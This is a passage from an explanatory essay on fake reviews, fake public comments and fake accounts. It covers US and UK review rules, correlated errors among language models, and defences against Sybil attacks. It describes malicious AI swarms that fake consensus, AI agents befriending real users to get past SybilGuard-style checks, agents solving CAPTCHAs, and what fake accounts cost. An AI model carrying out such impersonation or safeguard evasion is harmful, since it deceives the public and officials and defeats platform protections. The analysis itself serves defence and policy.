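Meng and colleagues counted every human-written Amazon review as real, though some may have come from paid reviewers. This was reasonable because they were testing whether people can recognise machine-written text, which is a different question from whether a review is honest.

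Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would make mistakes if it were used to find fake reviews. It would flag a review from a customer who used a kettle for a month, gave it four stars and asked a chatbot to tidy up three rough sentences about it. It would also miss a five-star review written without AI by someone recruited on Facebook who had never opened the box.

Using AI to polish a review does not affect the average rating if the customer picks the stars. It can still mislead people who read the text, for example if the chatbot adds that a month-old kettle "still works perfectly after a year" and the customer posts this without checking.

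### American and British rules

The FTC's rule on fake reviews took effect on October 21, 2024. According to Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule*, the agency's warning letters describe a fake review as one by someone who did not use the product, or one that misrepresents the reviewer's experience. Spero's statement that AI-generated reviews are illegal is therefore too broad. The tidied-up kettle review is lawful, but the invented year of use could make a review false whether a person or an AI wrote it. The rule also bans rewards that depend on a review being positive, so it covers the Facebook refunds even when the recruit likes the product.

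These practices were already illegal, but the FTC argued in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) that a specific rule would deter more people and make enforcement easier. The agency can now seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each review separately, ten fakes could cost a seller more than $500,000, far more per fake than the penalties in the net neutrality case. The rule covers review brokers and reputation management companies as well as sellers. Some consumer groups wanted it to impose duties on independent review platforms too, but the FTC said this was outside the scope of the rulemaking.

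On December 22, 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies about possible violations of its Consumer Reviews Rule. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls this the first public enforcement action under the rule. The FTC did not conclude in the letters that any company had broken the rule.

In Britain, posting or obtaining fake reviews has been automatically illegal since April 2025, as have paid reviews that do not clearly disclose the payment. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover. It also looks at how websites moderate and display reviews. The CMA examined more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). Amazon and Google gave the CMA undertakings on fake reviews after it investigated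 them under older law.

The first formal cases on fake reviews under the new law began in March 2026, when the CMA opened investigations into five businesses. One concerns whether Dignity, a funeral company, asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria. BCLP's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews* explains that another concerns whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps. Neither alleged practice requires AI. When the CMA announced the cases in *Fake and misleading reviews*, it had not concluded that anyone broke the law.

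Pangram's chief executive complained in TechRadar's *I'm an AI expert and here's why fake AI reviews are going* that neither the British act nor the CMA's draft guidance mentions AI. The omission is probably sensible, because a law about false experiences covers an invented review whether a chatbot, a script or an employee wrote it, and leaves honest customers free to use a chatbot.

### What a verified purchase proves

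Meng and colleagues recommend relying on purchase verification, since nobody can judge reviews reliably by reading them. A "verified purchase" label on Amazon shows that the reviewer bought the product there, but not who ultimately paid for it. Among the products in the Facebook study, 98% of the reviews Amazon later deleted had the label, compared with 96% of those it left up. Of the reviews Pangram flagged, 93% had it.

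The label does make each fake more expensive. Suppose a product sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The seller refunds the recruit but gets most of the price back from Amazon as payment for the sale. Under He and colleagues' formula, the seller loses about $19, made up of the $15 product and about $4.40 in sales tax, PayPal fees and Amazon's commission. That is far more than the 50 cents or so that the broadband industry paid per fake comment. But a genuine sale earns the seller $8, so three extra sales cover the cost of the fake. The ten fakes in the opening example would cost about $194, which 25 extra sales would cover.

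If the same product cost $20 to make, it would take more than eight extra sales to cover the cost of each fake review. The label is therefore a weaker deterrent for goods with high profit margins, and weakest for those that cost almost nothing to supply. With the same fees, one sale of a $25 piece of software could cover the cost of five fake reviews.

AI does not change these costs much. An agent could order the product and write the review, but the seller would still have to supply the product, pay the fees and find accounts with believable histories. The Trustpilot results fit this, since only unverified reviews shifted after new models came out.

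Verification also makes attacks on competitors more expensive, because the attacker has to pay the rival's full price. He and colleagues conclude that such attacks are unlikely on Amazon, both for this reason and because any benefit would be spread among all the rival's competitors. The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because lowering a rival's rating can cost less than raising one's own. Each one-star review of a rival's $25 product would cost about $27. If the product had 20 reviews, four of these would lower its average rating by half a star for about $110, compared with $194 to add half a star to one's own product.

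A site that counted only verified reviews would lose many honest ones. About 40% of the Trustpilot reviews were unverified, and they averaged about a star lower than verified reviews of the same companies. Fakes might explain part of that gap. Lerman and colleagues also suggest that businesses encourage satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, and that unhappy customers prefer anonymity. Leaving out unverified reviews could make the ratings too high.

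### How the incentives differ from politics

People who fake public comments usually want to influence one decision and may never learn whether the comments mattered. A seller who buys fake reviews can see within weeks whether sales have risen, and can spend some of the profit on more reviews. Sellers also have no final vote after which buying reviews becomes pointless, so suppliers get steady business, though the lead generators in the net neutrality case found plenty of repeat business in politics too.

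Sellers face a check that political operators mostly escape, because customers eventually use the product. The one-star reviews that followed the Facebook campaigns came partly from buyers who found the product worse than they expected. A legislator misled about public opinion gets no such prompt feedback. Fake praise may also make customers lose trust in a business, according to a George Mason University study covered in Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026), but that can only happen if customers realise the praise is fake.

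Platforms also have much more freedom to remove suspicious entries. IRS staff must consider every unique comment, even one that AI wrote, but Amazon can delete a review on suspicion. The company says in *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* that it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fakes in 2025. That figure does not show how many fakes Amazon missed or how many of the blocked reviews were honest.

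Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews of products in the Facebook study, and He and colleagues thought it chose the right ones to delete. But deletion took more than 100 days on average, while half of the recruitment campaigns lasted six days or less. Late deletion still protects future shoppers, whereas removing a false comment after a vote does not undo the vote. A platform may also have mixed incentives to act sooner, because it earns a commission on the sales that fake reviews bring in. Products with purchased reviews kept their better search positions for at least two months. He and colleagues note that Amazon could have moved these products down, but it did not appear to do so.

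## Independence of voices and agents that share a model

A count of opinions can overstate the evidence even when every opinion is honest and comes from a different person. For example, a thousand restaurant reviews give a reader little more evidence than one critic's column if the reviewers are all repeating that column instead of describing their own meals. AI agents could cause this problem without any fraud, because many people rely on the same few models.

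### Condorcet's theorem and the effective number of voices

The classic argument for trusting the majority vote of a large group is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is more than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with a probability that approaches 1. If p is 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

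Secret ballots do not guarantee this kind of independence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Jurors who never speak to each other may still have heard the same lying witness, so if one is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Statisticians measure the loss with an effective number of voices. Let ρ be the average correlation between two people's answers, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If each answer has variance σ², the average of n independent answers has variance σ²/n. With correlation, the variance grows to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The number of independent answers that would give the same variance is

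n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 voices with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent voices is 1,000/100.9, or about ten. A poll of ten independent answers would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, compared with three for a poll of 1,000. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two people, reduces the effective number from 1,000 to 91.

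Answers within a group can have a correlation of 0.1 when slightly less than a third of its members copy a chatbot. In a standard model of dependent voters, each person copies an opinion leader with probability c and otherwise decides alone. If the leader is a chatbot that is as accurate as the people, the correlation between two people's answers, ρ, equals c², because their answers are linked only when both copy. A correlation of 0.1 therefore requires c to be about 0.32.

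Copying a chatbot can make a group's majority less accurate even when the chatbot is more accurate than the people. Suppose that 1,000 people are each independently right 60% of the time, and that a third of them start copying a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The average person's accuracy rises to 70%. But when the chatbot is wrong, only about 40% of the group is right, so the majority is wrong. The majority is now right about 90% of the time, whereas without the chatbot it would almost always be right. If fewer than one person in six copied the chatbot, the rest would usually outvote its errors.

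These results apply only when there is a correct answer or a quantity to estimate. If a city asks residents whether they want a park or a car park, a resident who chose the park on a chatbot's advice still wants it and should count as one person in favour. Independence matters when officials treat the count as evidence about something else, such as whether a rule would put small firms out of business or what the residents who did not reply think.

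### Swarms that imitate independent people

An operator with a thousand accounts has one opinion, so the effective number of voices is one, however differently the accounts express it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) considers what such an operator could do on social media. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

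The main danger they describe is "synthetic consensus". Agents in many communities would express the same view and like supporting posts, so people who normally disagree would appear to agree. Many people adjust their opinions to what they think their peers believe, so some would adopt the view and pass it on. This could do more lasting damage than stuffing a ballot box, because real people would still hold correlated opinions after the fake accounts were deleted.

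Some of the article's evidence comes from real events. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. In laboratory experiments, language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs.

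The claims about swarms are forecasts. They include one operator directing thousands of personas, agents running millions of small experiments to find the most persuasive message, and campaigns eroding trust in elections until people accept emergency rule. Schroeder and colleagues describe these harms as conditional and give no example of a real campaign with all five capabilities.

Past campaigns give some reason for scepticism. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove some limits of an operation run by people, such as its cost and slow pace. But if the Russian operation's main problem was that most users never saw its posts, producing more would not necessarily have helped. A swarm might reach more people by joining their communities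 and winning followers, but this prediction is untested. The article acknowledges that people may also come to distrust unfamiliar accounts and rely more on small groups and established news outlets.

An operator who only wants to fill a comment docket would gain little from a swarm, because agents don't need to build relationships or remember anything to file comments.

To counter swarms, Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor accounts continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits of that monitoring, and to test their detectors on simulated swarms. They also propose strengthening proof of identity while still allowing anonymous posting, stopping swarm content from earning advertising money, and setting up an "AI Influence Observatory" to share evidence about incidents. Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide suspicious posts. Platforms that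 refused to comply could lose access to app stores or advertising markets. The proposal that Schroeder and colleagues consider riskiest is to deploy clearly labelled defensive agents that spread counter-messages, because a government could abuse them.

Looking for coordination avoids the need to judge which posts are true. But real grassroots movements also coordinate, and the article concedes that they are hard to distinguish from swarms.

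### One agent each, from a handful of models

If ten thousand bus passengers get the reasons for their complaints from the same model, a mistake by that model can appear in thousands of complaints. If they use models from different companies, their complaints might contain different mistakes.

Agents that use different models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from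 different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none.

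*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective voices to nine models from seven families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

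Combining correlated votes can still improve accuracy. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, calculated that 21 AI judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single judge on it.

These studies used questions with known correct answers, and the models received no instructions from people with different interests. Such instructions can make agents somewhat more independent. When members of an Arbitrum voting pool gave their agents different preferences, for example, the votes split. A cyclist who tells an agent to oppose the removal of a bike lane contributes their own opinion, unlike someone who asks the agent what to think about the plan. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation between public comments that people write with AI, so it is unclear how far the number of independent opinions falls below the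 number of commenters.

### Conventions among agents

Agents may become even more alike if they can respond to each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters as a "name". Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could remember its last five rounds, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

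With each of the four models tested, the whole group eventually settled on one letter. Groups of 200 agents did so too. No letter was better than the others, yet groups settled on some much more often than chance would explain.

Testing the agents one at a time would not always have revealed this bias. When agents running Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M, they picked M 50.8% of the time in their first round, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By the third round, they picked it 56.3% of the time, because they reacted differently to successes and failures with the two letters. As M became more common, agents were more likely to succeed with it and keep using it.

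Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and on which letter was established. The 2% figure was a single agent in a group of 48. In one case, the group abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%.

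*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which shares an author with this study, cites it for the possibility that swarms will develop their own norms. The experiment's conditions were very different, though. Its agents earned points for matching each other and had no reason to prefer any letter, whereas an agent filing a comment on a tax has a user with a stake in the result and gains nothing by agreeing with other agents. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. The result is more relevant to places where agents read each other's arguments before voting, such as a DAO's forum. An organiser there who had tested each agent separately could still be surprised by how they behave as a group.

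### AI-written peer reviews

Academic peer review is a good real-world test of what happens when people who should judge independently use the same tools. Editors ask several experts to read a paper because each may notice different problems. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes its reviews, so researchers can check whether reviewers still notice different problems.

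In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), the AI-detection company Pangram classed 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written. More than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. ICLR lets reviewers use AI to improve their writing, but having it write the whole review may break the conference's code of ethics. In the company's own test on reviews from 2022, the detector did not class any human-written review as fully AI-generated.

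Other detectors give very different figures. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, ran two, MELD and GigaCheck, on ICLR reviews from several years. MELD flagged 39.5% of a set of human reviews that an AI had only polished, so its higher figures probably include many reviews that an AI edited but didn't write.

Gusev also used a language model to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review lists five problems, another lists eight and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

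| ICLR year | Flagged by MELD | Flagged by GigaCheck | Overlap between two reviews | New problems in a third review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.8% | 6.17 |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 5.8% | 8.9% | 6.11 |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 6.38 |
| 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% | 12.0% | 6.12 |
| 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% | 21.3% | 5.46 |

The last two rows are the most comparable, because Gusev collected those reviews while discussion was still under way and used final versions for the earlier years. Overlap nearly doubled between 2026 and 2027, but the number of new problems that extra reviews added fell by a much smaller proportion. By Gusev's averages, a second review added about 6.6 new problems in 2026 and about 6.2 in 2027, while the number added by a third review fell by about 11%.

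AI probably caused some of the rise in overlap between reviews. Among recent reviews of the same paper, pairs that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than pairs it did not flag. Similar wording cannot explain the whole gap, since having an AI rewrite human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point. However, overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. This may be because reviewers used AI in ways that MELD missed. ICLR also changed its form in 2027 to ask for "critical" weaknesses, which might have led reviewers to the same few problems.

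Reviews that AI writes from scratch show a larger effect. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Some agreement is desirable because a good paper should impress every reviewer, but the weak correlation with human scores suggests that the agents also shared standards, or mistakes, that people did not.

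*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of papers in *Nature* journals, reports that one AI reviewer found 26.9% of the criticisms that human reviewers had made, and three together found 46.3%. If each had independently found 26.9%, the three would have found about 61%. Part of that shortfall could arise because some criticisms are harder for any reviewer to find.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is compatible with the evidence on overlap, because an editor might improve a panel by replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI but lose useful criticism by replacing all three. Better design may reduce that loss. *ScholarPeer* (2026), which divides the work of reviewing among several AI agents, scored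 0.31 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and at most 0.25 for simpler AI reviewers.

More overlap does not necessarily change decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML, another large AI conference, which randomly assigned some reviewers and papers to either a ban on AI or a policy that allowed limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or acceptances. This is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison between years, but it provides little evidence about reviews written entirely by AI, which neither policy allowed. Also, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI anyway, so the two groups differed less than intended.

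### People already copy each other

One objection is that human voters have never been independent either. They follow parties, churches, newspapers and friends, and their ballots still count in full. Economists and statisticians were modelling human opinion leaders decades before chatbots. In Kohli's data, ten human annotators were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though this was still about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

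The objection is right about political rights. Someone who votes as their priest advises gets a full vote, and someone who comments as their chatbot advises should have the same standing. The objection is less convincing about evidence, because opinions in a society with many sources of advice keep much of their independence. In the earlier example, about a third of the group copied one source, which reduced the effective number of voices from 1,000 to ten. If the copiers were spread evenly over ten unrelated newspapers, the correlation would fall to 0.01 and the effective number would rise to 91. It may be higher still with rival newspapers, since a left-wing paper's errors can offset a right-wing paper's. The studies of shared errors suggest that ten AI models would provide much less variety than ten newspapers.

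People usually join a party or a union because they share its aims, so a member who sends its letter is expressing a judgement that is at least partly their own. A passenger who uses a chatbot to write a complaint about a bus has probably not chosen the chatbot for its views on transport. The chatbot's influence is also harder to see, because officials can recognise a union's form letter but cannot tell that a thousand differently worded comments got their main argument from one model.

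Chatbots could sometimes make people more independent. Someone who has only read one newspaper might ask a chatbot for the case against that paper's position and change their mind. Someone might also use an agent to explain a local problem that no political party has noticed. Whether this outweighs the copying depends on how people use the tools, and the peer review figures suggest that even experts with a duty to think for themselves may fail to do so.

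Officials can reduce the problem by asking for facts that a model is unlikely to know, such as how late a particular bus was. A thousand passengers who report their own waiting times supply a thousand observations, even if one chatbot wrote every sentence. The problem is harder to reduce for opinions. Some methods give extra weight to views shared by people from opposing groups, on the assumption that such agreement is hard to fake. But if both groups asked the same model, they may agree because of its advice.

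## Detecting fake participants and making identities costly

Asking for first-hand facts helps an official weigh evidence, but an official counting supporters also needs to know whether a thousand accounts belong to a thousand people. An institution can make accounts harder or more expensive to open, or it can accept every submission and look for fakes afterwards. Computer scientists have understood since 2002 why neither approach can catch every fake.

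### Why an account does not prove a separate person

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research proved that one party can always pose as many participants unless some authority vouches for identities, or all participants have nearly the same resources and take the same test at the same time.

A computer can observe only the messages it receives from accounts, and one person can open any number of accounts. The system can test whether two accounts have different owners only by setting a task that one owner could not do for both.

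1. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An operator with ρ times that participant's resources can do it ρ times, and so gets ρ accounts.
2. If the system tests accounts at different times, the operator can pass the test for one account and then reuse the same resources for the next. The number of accounts then has no limit.
3. The system might instead let members vouch for newcomers and admit anyone who has q vouchers. Once an operator holds q accounts, those accounts can vouch for as many others as the operator likes.
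4. If members test newcomers at different times, even an operator who can afford only one account can show a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, that makes 100 identities.

A public comment form meets none of the conditions for the exception. It stays open for weeks and must serve people with old phones as well as companies with data centres.

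An authority that issues identities avoids the problem, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that it issues exactly one to each person. An electoral register is an obvious example of such an authority, but others are easy to overlook. A website that allows one vote per internet address relies on the organisations that hand out addresses, and Douceur warned that a change in how they do so could unintentionally ruin the check.

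The proof does not rule out useful defences. In the first step, the operator gets only as many accounts as their resources allow, so requiring enough resources for each account could keep an attack small.

### The price of an account

Suppose an operator wants 20,000 false accounts, about the number of emails in the South Coast campaign. What would they cost?

A site can require computing work for each new account. In Douceur's example, the site sends a random number, and the visitor's machine searches for values that make a hash (a fixed-length code computed from the data) end in a certain number of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the site can check an answer almost instantly. If one puzzle takes a laptop 30 seconds, 20,000 puzzles take it about a week. An operator who could rent a similar machine for 5 cents an hour would pay roughly $8. To raise the cost to $1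 per account, the site would have to give every honest visitor a puzzle that ran for 20 hours. The wait would be even longer on an old phone, and operators could still reduce their costs by using specialised hardware.

A refundable deposit works better in one respect, because the same $10 cannot back two accounts at once. If a site holds $10 from each participant for 60 days, an operator with 20,000 accounts needs $200,000 at the start. The operator gets that money back, though, and at 5% annual interest, tying it up costs about $1,640, or 8 cents per account. An honest participant with $10 to spare loses the same 8 cents. The deposit becomes a serious deterrent only if the site confiscates it from fakes, and then any real person it mistakes for a fake loses $10 too. A DAO could reasonably ask for deposits, but a public agency would struggle to justify taking money from people before letting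 them object to a rule.

Most large platforms text a code to anyone opening an account, and vendors sell access to phone numbers that can receive these codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked the prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. At those prices, 20,000 verifications would cost $5,200 in the United States and $98,600 in Japan. Jon Roozenbeek, a co-author of the study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

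The list price of a verification is not quite its full cost. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If buyers also had to pay for failures, a 26-cent verification would cost about $1.24 from the first vendor and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference arises because platforms now block numbers from business phone services.

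The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo identification. This suggests that national rules on SIM cards can raise the cost of false accounts, though they do little for a platform that accepts foreign numbers. In April 2025, Britain passed a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards to supply verification codes. The price data end too early to show whether the law helps.

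Stricter checks have not eliminated the market either. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a wholesaler advertising TikTok accounts that had supposedly passed China's real-name registration.

Most honest people need only a few seconds to enter a code sent to their phone. Requiring a code excludes anyone without a phone, and may exclude the second member of a couple who share one. It also gives the institution a phone number that could identify a whistleblower.

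### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHA puzzles have been getting less effective at stopping bots for years. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found that people were right 50–85% of the time, compared with 85–100% for bots in published results. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich solved Google's image challenges with 100% accuracy, according to the United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*.

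Many of those bots were programs built for one kind of puzzle. General-purpose agents are less consistent. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on uncluttered pages and 62% of the harder versions. On eight kinds of puzzle, the paper also checked whether the clicks and drags were a believable way to reach the answer. With that check, Opus 4.6 dropped from 88% to 24%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 45%.

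New puzzle designs can widen the gap between people and models, at least for a while. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that models solved older puzzles 80–100% of the time. They then created 27 kinds of puzzle around things that agents do badly, such as tracking information that appears over several steps. People solved 98.8% of these, taking about 31 seconds each, while GPT-5.2 solved 5.9%. The gap is partly due to selection, because Liu and colleagues kept the puzzles that models had failed in early trials. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested in both studies.

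Reports from September 2026 differ on how well AI agents solve CAPTCHAs. An Anthropic security report described an agent that was stumped by one (recounted in Capelouto, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, 2026), while an OpenAI engineer said that GPT-6 Astra had finished all 48 levels of a game of deliberately frustrating CAPTCHAs (Lausson, *« I'm Not a Robot »*, 2026). Schneier (*Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, 2026) compared the two stories and concluded that it was hard to know what to believe. Both could be true, since the first is about a single attempt at one puzzle and the second is about a different model.

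An operator with money can get past CAPTCHAs whether or not AI can solve them. *COGNITION* (2025) quotes prices of 0.5 to 2 cents per puzzle for services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. It estimates that AI costs less than 10 cents per success on easy puzzles and ten to a hundred times more on the hardest. At 2 cents each, human solvers would handle 20,000 puzzles for $400. Even a CAPTCHA that no machine could solve would show only that a human was present, and the same person could solve it 20,000 times. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026) accepts a similar point and proposes treating CAPTCHAs as a charge on each attempt instead of a test of humanity.

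CAPTCHAs take up honest users' time. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) measured more than 3,600 people using Google's reCAPTCHA and found that it took them 3.5 seconds on average, or about 10 seconds when they had to label images. It used these results to estimate that people had spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA in 13 years. If a puzzle took 31 seconds, 20,000 honest commenters would spend a total of 172 hours on it, and about 240 would fail at the first attempt. Disabled people who rely on an agent to fill in forms might not get through at all.

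### Using friendships to limit fake accounts

An operator can buy phone numbers, but may find it harder to get thousands of real people to befriend fake accounts. Yu explains in *Distributed Computing Column 43* that, because of this difficulty, a social network has few links between honest users and fake accounts, even though honest users have many links with each other and fake accounts can have any number among themselves. *Survey of Sybil Attacks in Social Networks* (2015) calls a link between an honest user and a fake account an attack edge.

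*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses random walks through a social network to detect fake accounts. A random walk starts at one user, moves to a friend picked by chance, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. SybilGuard fixes each user's random choices in advance, which makes cheating harder. An honest user checks a stranger by seeing whether a walk from their own account meets one from the stranger's. If both are honest, the walks will probably meet among honest users. If the stranger is fake, its walk will probably stay among the fakes, because few friendships link them to honest users.

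The method fails when an honest user's walk enters the fake region, which is more likely on a long walk. In a network of a million honest users with ten friends each, there are ten million possible steps from one honest user to another. If 1,000 attack edges connect this network to the fake region, the chance of crossing one is about 1 in 10,000 at each step. A walk of 2,000 steps therefore has about an 18% chance of crossing an attack edge, compared with 0.2% for a walk of 20 steps.

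*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, improves on SybilGuard mainly by using shorter walks. Each user takes many walks, with lengths on the order of log n in a network of n honest users, and registers a cryptographic key on the last link of each. A user accepts a stranger if their walks share a last link, up to a limit on the number of strangers accepted through any one link. To register a fake among honest users, the operator has to send a walk through an attack edge, and a walk this short can reach only a limited set of last links. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (2013) explains that each attack edge therefore lets in at most on the order of log n fake accounts. In experiments with a million users, Yu and colleagues (2008) found that SybilLimit accepted about 200 times fewer fakes than SybilGuard.

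For a million users, log n is about 14 using the natural logarithm or 20 using base 2, and the exact bound includes a constant. If each attack edge admitted 20 fakes, an operator would need 1,000 friendships with real people to get 20,000 accounts accepted. The guarantee holds only while the number of attack edges is well below n/log n, or about 50,000. With 50,000 attack edges, a 20-step walk has nearly a 10% chance of crossing one.

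The assumption that attack edges are rare may not hold against AI agents. The 2015 survey says people formed links through "trust and prior communication", and an agent can now supply the communication. If 5,000 agents each befriended ten real people over a few months, they would reach the 50,000. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) reports that both systems are vulnerable when an operator compromises well-connected users, so the agents might need fewer friends if they chose popular ones. No published trial shows how many real people such agents could befriend, so this weakness is plausible but not demonstrated. Platforms could count only links that are hard to get by chatting, such as those between people who have met.

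These defences can also reject real people. Walks that start from someone with only two friends, or from a recent immigrant whose friends mostly know each other, may seldom reach the rest of the network. Most public agencies could not use the method because they have no record of who knows whom, and they probably shouldn't collect one.

### Matching duplicates

An agency that cannot keep fake participants out can search for them after they comment. The oldest method is to look for copied text. Software splits each comment into overlapping runs of, say, five words. It then calculates the similarity of two comments by dividing the number of distinct runs they share by the number that appear in either. If two letters each have 100 distinct runs and share 80, there are 120 distinct runs between them, so their similarity is 80/120, or 67%.

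Matching comments by their wording works well on form letters and on templates with swapped synonyms, like those in the net neutrality docket, but it misses letters that a language model has written from scratch. Software that compares meanings can group those too, but it will also include letters from unconnected people who hold the same opinion for the same reason. Either kind of match shows that comments are similar, but not that any of the commenters are fake. Agencies can safely use matching to sort comments into groups, because sorting excludes nobody. Deleting all but one copy would discard comments from real people, such as union members who sent the same letter, along with forged ones.

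### Detecting AI-written text

Detectors of machine-written text may be improving. Leading chatbots of early 2025 did no better than chance at spotting AI-written Amazon reviews, but *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that frontier models can now tell from a single text whether a human or an AI wrote it.

Even a good detector makes many mistakes on a large docket. Suppose 20,000 people write their own comments and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 200. The share of flags that are wrong depends on how many machine-written comments there are. If an operator adds 200 and the detector catches 90%, it flags 180 machine-written comments and 200 human ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If the operator adds 20,000, it flags 18,000 machine-written comments and the same 200 human ones, so about 99% of its flags are right. An official looking at one flagged comment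 cannot tell how much to trust the flag without some idea of how many comments are machine-written.

The same detector is more useful for estimating that total, which doesn't require deciding which individual comments to throw out. If it flags 10% of a docket, the machine-written share is about (10% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 10.1%. The estimate depends on the error rates being right for public comments, and a short, angry comment may differ a lot from the essays a company used to test its detector.

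A more basic problem is that real people also submit machine-written text. Suppose 3,000 of the 20,000 genuine commenters had a chatbot write their comments. The detector would correctly flag 2,700 of these and wrongly flag 170 of the other 17,000. All 2,870 are real people who meant what they sent. People who find writing hard or are writing in a second language have the most reason to use a chatbot, so they would be hurt most if an agency discarded flagged comments.

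### Timing, networks and coordination

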